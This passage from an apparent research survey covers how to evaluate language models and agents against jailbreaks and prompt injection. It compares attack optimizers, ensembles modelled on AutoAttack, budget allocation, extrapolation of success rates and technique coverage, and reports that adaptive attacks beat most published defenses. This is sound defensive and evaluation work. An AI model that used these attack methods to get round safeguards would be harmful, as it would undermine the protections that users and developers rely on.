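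They also tested whether more varied attacks make better training material, by rewarding RL-Hammer for strategies that its earlier attacks didn't explain. They trained a fresh model on the attacks from each of five successive phases and tested it on another unseen family. With the reward, that family's success rate fell from 50% in the first phase to 20% in the last, while without it the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The trends favor variety, but the success rate with the reward started 30 points higher and ended only five points lower.

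*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for variety. It broke jailbreaks down into skills, the basic tricks that an attack combines, and found that most new jailbreaks reuse skills from older ones. Training on varied combinations of those skills protected models against unseen attacks. Damianakis and Psounis report that protection improved as the training covered more skills, even when the number of training examples stayed the same, so the gain can't come simply from seeing more attacks.

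This also suggests why repairs sometimes carry over between optimizers. Two optimizers that search differently may still find prompts built from the same skills, and training on one's prompts would then protect against the other's. A second optimizer would add little to the repair in that case, but it could add a lot if it found an unfamiliar skill.

AI developers have run into the same problem. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's account of training a model to recognize malicious instructions in tool results. Early versions became more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that a user had pasted in. As with the classifiers, the training had taught the model something about where attacks appear. Damianakis and Psounis add that Google DeepMind trains Gemini on a broad range of attacks because training on hand-written ones may not protect it against others.

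### What filters show

A developer can also screen the model's input instead of changing the model. Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity filter nearly stopped GCG but had no effect on PAIR's success rate. If we interpreted this result as we would the result of a repair, GCG and PAIR would seem to belong to different failure classes.

A filter screens prompts by how they look and doesn't change how the model behaves once a prompt gets through. The filter stopped the gibberish that GCG produces when nothing discourages it, but GCG recovered most of its success once adapted to the filter, so the weakness it exploits doesn't depend on highly improbable text.

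BEAST's strings are more fluent than GCG's, and the ones that Howe and colleagues sampled passed their perplexity filter. Training classifiers against GCG also protected them against BEAST. An evaluator going by the filter would put the two attacks in separate classes, but the training result suggests that both exploit a weakness to optimized text at the end of a prompt.

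## How should an evaluation combine optimizers?

Researchers who test image classifiers faced this question several years earlier. A classifier can mislabel an image after changes too small for a person to notice, and by 2020 they had published dozens of defenses against such changes. Many of these defenses failed when someone attacked them more competently. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every model, and the model fails on an image if any of the attacks succeeds.

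| Attack | Search rule | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Gradient steps that adjust their own size | Cross-entropy, the usual training loss |
| APGD-DLR | The same | A ratio of differences between the classifier's scores |
| FAB | Gradient steps | The smallest change that alters the label |
| Square Attack | Random search without gradients | The classifier's scores |

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers from published defenses. All but one were less accurate under attack than the original papers reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points.

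The two APGD attacks show how much the objective matters when the search rule stays the same. On one defended classifier, APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%. With the other objective and a few restarts, it lowered accuracy to 44.5%. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right label. This classifier was so confident that the probability rounded to 1 and nearly every entry of the gradient rounded to 0, which left the search with no direction to follow. The DLR objective avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

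$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score for the right label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the right label scores 10 and the next two score 4 and 2, the result is −0.75. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves it unchanged, so overconfidence can't hide the gradient.

Croce and Hein combine different kinds of attack because any one attack may fail badly on some models, and because attacks with similar success rates may break different images. The first reason seems to matter far more in their results. Across the 49 classifiers, the four attacks together never lowered accuracy by more than 2.2 points beyond the best single attack. But the best attack varied between classifiers, and a poorly chosen one could fail badly. On one classifier, FAB didn't break a single image, while Square Attack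 cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%.

Language models should also be tested with several optimizers, because one that works well on one model may not on another. GPTFuzzer, for example, beat PAIR on DeepSeek R1 but did far worse on MiniMax-M2. AutoAttack's fixed settings are also worth copying, because they prevent the author of a defense from testing it with a badly tuned attack. AutoAttack fixes the search procedures, which run afresh on each model. A fixed list of jailbreak prompts isn't equivalent, because developers can train on it.

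Other features of AutoAttack carry over less well to language models. Every test image has a correct label, so AutoAttack needs no judge and extra attacks can't add false positives. All four attacks search the images within a fixed distance of the original, but nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for prompts. Even for images, Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still used it on image models, citing earlier advice to use adaptive and diverse attacks and to check that they have converged.

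### Choosing attacks under a budget

Suppose an evaluator has 100 requests and three attacks: an LLM-driven attacker (L), a random search (R), and a gradient-guided token search (G). A pilot run gives these invented results.

| Attacks | Cost | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| L | 4 | 60 |
| R | 2 | 55 |
| G | 10 | 40 |
| L and R | 6 | 70 |
| R and G | 12 | 80 |
| L and G | 14 | 85 |
| All three | 16 | 88 |

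L and R have the highest individual success rates, but together they break only 70 requests because both succeed on the same 45. With a budget of 14, the best choice is L and G, which together break 85, although G has the lowest success rate alone and uses the most budget.

Repeatedly adding the attack that breaks the most new requests per unit of cost is a shortcut that can leave much of the budget unspent. R comes first, with 27.5 requests per unit, compared with 15 for L and 4 for G. After R, L would add 15 requests at a cost of 4, or 3.75 per unit, and G would add 25 at a cost of 10, or 2.5 per unit, so L comes next. G could still add 18 requests, but it costs 10 and only 8 remains. R and L together break 70 requests and use less than half of the budget.

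Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, use this greedy rule to assemble attacks on image classifiers. They built two sets of attacks, each using a single classifier, and applied them to 45 other defenses. In all but one case, the results were at least as good as those of existing sets, including AutoAttack. They also prove that the greedy set breaks at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best set using the same share of the budget could break. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an attack never adds more to a set than it would add to a part of that set. But the guarantee covers only the share of the budget that the greedy set uses, which is 6 in the example, so the evaluator can still waste the other 8.

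With a handful of attacks, an evaluator can avoid the problem by checking every combination. Ten attacks form only 1,023 combinations, and computing their coverage takes no new runs once the pilot has recorded which requests each attack succeeded on. But the final coverage figure should be measured on different requests, because the best of many combinations in a pilot will have scored highest partly by chance.

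The sole-breaker counts are 18 for G, 8 for L and 3 for R, a very different ranking from the one by success rate. They are a good guide to which attack to drop, provided that the evaluator drops one at a time and recalculates the counts after each. If the pilot had also included a near-copy of G that broke the same 40 requests, both versions would have had a count of 0, but dropping both would lose the 18 requests that no other attack broke.

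### What the attacks should differ in

An evaluator who runs GCG, PGD and ADC on the same token-forcing loss uses three search rules but only one objective and one search space. If the target reply is badly chosen, all three may fail together, much as a good search rule failed on the overconfident classifier because it used cross-entropy. The repair experiments also gave different results for attacks that reword the request and attacks that leave it intact, and these attacks differ in search space. A small portfolio should therefore vary the objective and the search space before adding a second search rule of the same kind.

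| Attack | What it tries | What guides it | Why include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Random variations of the request | Nothing | Provides the baseline that other attacks must beat |
| Templates and encodings | Wrappers that people have already published | A fixed list | Covers tricks already in circulation |
| LLM-driven attacker | Rewordings of the request | Replies and a judge's ratings | Tests defenses that recognize the original wording |
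| Token search | Strings added to the request | Probability of a target reply | Reaches text that a language model would rarely write |

Which optimizers to use depends on who might attack the system. For an open-weight model, all of them make sense. If outsiders can reach the model only through an API, the evaluator can run the token search on an open model instead, or use output probabilities if the API provides them. A developer with access to the weights may also want to report a white-box result separately, as a warning about what a better black-box attack might find.

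Each attack also needs a comparable amount of tuning, on models or requests outside the final test. Otherwise, a count of the cases that only one attack breaks may mostly reflect which attacks were tuned more. Giving each attack the same number of attempts is also unfair, because some attacks use far more computation per attempt. Damianakis and Psounis found that one attempt took 0.6 GPU-seconds with AUTOPI, their prompt injection attack, and 14.5 with PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies. They gave each attack the same total computation, including any training, which allowed 529 attempts per scenario with one version of AUTOPI and 32 with PIMiner.

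An evaluation also has to attack the whole system as users would meet it, with its filters and system prompt in place. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Once attackers adapted to the defenses, success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12. In a milder test of their own, Damianakis and Psounis replayed injections that had worked on an undefended agent against three versions with added defenses. Between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again. They treat these figures as lower bounds because they did not adapt the injections to the defenses.

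### How much to spend on reruns

A small experiment with ensembles shows that part of the budget should go to repeating attacks. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves situations it reaches and returns to them to explore further. The study used it to look for prompt injections against a GPT-4o-mini agent that could read files, send email and run commands. An alert counted as a verified attack only if a planted instruction led directly to a dangerous action that succeeded.

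| Search | Alerts | Verified attacks | Types of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enhanced search, 180 seconds | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| One simple search, 180 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three searches with one strategy, 60 seconds each | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Three searches with different strategies, 60 seconds each | 16 | 2 | 2 |

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that one long, enhanced search finds more attacks, while an ensemble finds more types of attack, but the evidence for this is thin. Both attacks found by the mixed ensemble came from one of its three searches, which used a simple strategy, so combining strategies added no variety. In another experiment, with a filter in front of the agent, a single 150-second run of the same strategy found six attacks of three types, more than either ensemble.

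Luck probably explains much of this. When the researchers repeated one configuration with five random seeds, the number of alerts ranged from 0 to 16, and they estimate that 70% to 90% of alerts across their experiments were false. Nearly all the other comparisons, including the one between ensembles and long runs, used a single seed. The case study therefore supports rerunning searches more than it supports combining optimizers.

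They also ran up to 100 copies of the search with different seeds. The number of verified attacks kept growing, to 54, but the number of types stopped at four after about 20 copies. Reruns may eventually exhaust the types of attack one optimizer can find, which would be a good reason to add another, or the simple test environment may have contained few other types.

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, send each attack prompt to the target repeatedly with random seeds and call the prompt's expected success rate its discoverability. Resending a prompt shows whether it works reliably or succeeded by chance, but only rerunning the search can show whether the optimizer would find such a prompt again.

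### Estimating what a larger budget would find

Real attackers may make far more attempts than an evaluator can afford. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the success rate at a large budget from a small sample. Their method, SABER, gives each request its own chance of success per attempt. It assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$, this leads to

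$$\mathrm{ASR}@N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. In practice, the evaluator makes $n$ attempts at each request, fits $\alpha$ to the numbers of successes, and extrapolates from the measured rate:

$$\mathrm{ASR}@N \approx 1 - (1 - \mathrm{ASR}@n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 100 attempts per request break 80% of requests and $\alpha$ is 0.4, then 1,000 attempts should break about 92%, and reaching 95% should take 3,200. A larger $\alpha$ means that the remaining requests fall faster. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formulas are clear.)

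A simpler method would use each request's observed success rate to calculate its chance of surviving $N$ attempts, but it would underestimate the risk for requests that never broke in the sample. A request with a 0.2% chance of breaking per attempt has an 82% chance of surviving 100 attempts. If it does, the simpler method predicts that it will never break, even though it has an 86% chance of breaking in 1,000 attempts.

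Feng and colleagues tested both methods with three attacks, two target models and two judges, on 159 HarmBench requests. When they used 100 attempts to predict the attack success rate at 1,000, the average error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the simple method. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate under one judge was 92.6%, compared with predictions of 89.4% from SABER and 77.2% from the simple method. SABER's error rose only to 2.9 points with data from 40 requests.

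In the allocation example, SABER could estimate whether more attempts with L would break as many requests as adding G. Suppose that L writes each prompt independently and that 4 units of the budget allow it 100 attempts per request. Using all 14 units on L would then allow 350. With an $\alpha$ of 0.4, L would break about 76 requests, well short of the 85 that L and G break together. With an $\alpha$ of 0.8, L would reach 85 without G. Both cases are plausible, since Feng and colleagues often found values below 1.

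SABER depends on attempts being independent, but attempts within a PAIR conversation or a GCG run are not. An evaluator could treat each complete run as one attempt, though 100 GCG runs per request would take a lot of compute. The Beta distribution rules out requests that can never break, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. SABER also extrapolates the judge's false positives along with the real successes.

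### Counting kinds of attack as well as requests

AUTOPI shows how an evaluation can report the variety of successful attacks as well as the success rate. It uses a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how they work on the model, such as by disguising their source or appealing to authority. The taxonomy has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 narrower sub-techniques. A language model writes one injection for each sub-technique and then revises the ones that fail. Technique coverage is the share of the 34 techniques that succeed at least once anywhere in the test.

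Damianakis and Psounis compared two versions of AUTOPI with other attacks against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks. One version repeatedly revises a strong handwritten injection, and the other sweeps the taxonomy. Climbing the Hill is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

| Attack | ASR | Techniques that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, revising one injection | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
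| AUTOPI, sweeping the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| All AUTOPI runs combined | 70.6% | 32 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |

Adding the sweep to the revising version more than doubled the computation and raised the success rate by only 2.4 points. It also raised the number of techniques known to work from 20 to 32, a gain that an evaluator who looked only at success rates would miss. The additional techniques are valuable to a developer who needs varied examples for training. Climbing the Hill broke the most scenarios, and more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority.

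Damianakis and Psounis report a similar result for another system, ASPIRE. A search that only refined known attacks had a higher success rate than one that only explored (45.5% vs. 40.0%) but found fewer unique vulnerabilities (24 vs. 81). The choice of metric also affected which defense looked best. The defense that lowered the success rate most removed 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities, while another removed 18.8%.

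One weakness of technique coverage is that it grows with the number of successes, so a fair comparison uses the same number for each optimizer. With 98 successes each, AUTOPI's sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5, a much smaller lead than 31 to 22. Another weakness is that AUTOPI searches the same taxonomy used to score it. To limit this advantage, the researchers had a language model label every successful injection from its text alone, without telling the model which attack had produced it.

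Two techniques may belong to one failure class, so technique coverage doesn't measure how many separate weaknesses were found. The list of techniques can also leave out whole kinds of attack. AUTOPI has no token-level optimizer, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how the model responds to optimized strings.

Attacks on a well-defended model may succeed too rarely to compare optimizers reliably. No attack succeeded in more than 6 of the 97 scenarios tested on Claude Haiku 5.5. AUTOPI's reported lead of 20% to 50% over the other attacks on that model amounts to one or two scenarios.

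### What developers do now

Google has come close to the mixture described above. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes three attacks that differ in search space, search rule and access. One searches over ordinary language with access to the target's probability scores, and another is a version of TAP that has access only to the target's replies. The third appends random tokens to an injection and keeps those that make success more likely. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes running a suite of adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of the model.

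Google DeepMind (2025) gives one reason for automating testing as the fact that manual testing is slow, but human testers still have a role. Google uses specialist red teams and external programs to discover new attacks on its Workspace products. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* divides the work similarly, with people helping to find varied problems and automated systems generating more examples.

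OpenAI has since put much of this variety into the training of a single attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) presents an attacker trained by self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn together. Damianakis and Psounis report that the attacker converged on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against one defender. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI trains it against different defenders on a broad set of scenarios. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. The two models are four months apart and probably differ in other ways, so the figure doesn't isolate GPT-Red's contribution.

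Damianakis and Psounis also describe recent reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", and it includes adaptive tests of coding and computer use that deliberately favor the attacker. Both companies also replay attacks from a public competition, which adds human ideas to the automated ones. For Gemini 4, Google DeepMind rewards its automated attacker for new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings. It doesn't publish its list of strategies or any coverage figures, so outsiders can't tell how much variety the reward produced.

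### The case against portfolios

Each extra attack uses money that could pay for more requests, more human testing or a better attacking model. An evaluator can avoid much of this expense by running the cheapest attack first and using each later attack only on the requests that the earlier ones failed to break. In the example, running R on all 100 requests costs 2. If cost is proportional to the number of requests, running L on the 45 that R missed costs 1.8, and running G on the remaining 30 costs 3. The three attacks still break 88 requests, and the total cost is 6.8, well within the budget of 14.

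Running L only on the requests that R fails to break saves computation but leaves the overlap between the attacks unknown. A pilot that runs every attack on a sample of requests would measure it. The real saving may also be smaller, since an attack tends to use all the computation it is allowed on the requests that remain. The saving would be small for an attack that does most of its computation in training, before it attacks any request.

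False positives are a more serious objection, because union coverage accumulates the judge's mistakes across every attack. Suppose G gets ten judged replies per request, and the judge wrongly flags 2.3% of failed replies, as in the FAR.AI tests. If the errors are independent, a request that G never breaks has a 21% chance of counting as broken. L and R leave 30 requests unbroken, so judge errors alone could give G about six sole-breaker successes, a third of its 18. These successes most need checking because they make an unusual attack look valuable, and a person can read all 18. Comparing the portfolio with reruns that produce the same number of judged replies also helps. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure of selecting and combining replies, since a judge's accuracy on single replies doesn't show how its errors accumulate.

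If an evaluation only has to decide whether a model is safe to release, a single strong, adaptive attack is enough when it succeeds. If the attack breaks nearly every request, the model is plainly not robust, and further attacks can't change that conclusion. On the three easier parts of AgentDojo, Climbing the Hill broke 96.9% of scenarios, which left at most 3.1% for other attacks to break.

It is much weaker when the strong attack fails, which is when a developer would like to claim that the model is robust. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4. An adaptive attacker, free to use any technique, had 150 attempts at each scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the model resisted every attempt in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could use only turn injection, which disguises planted text as part of the conversation's structure, that figure fell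 to 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique, so its search must have missed many successful attacks. An evaluator with one strong attacker can therefore get some of the benefit of a portfolio without building another optimizer, by running that attacker several times and restricting it to a different family of techniques each time.
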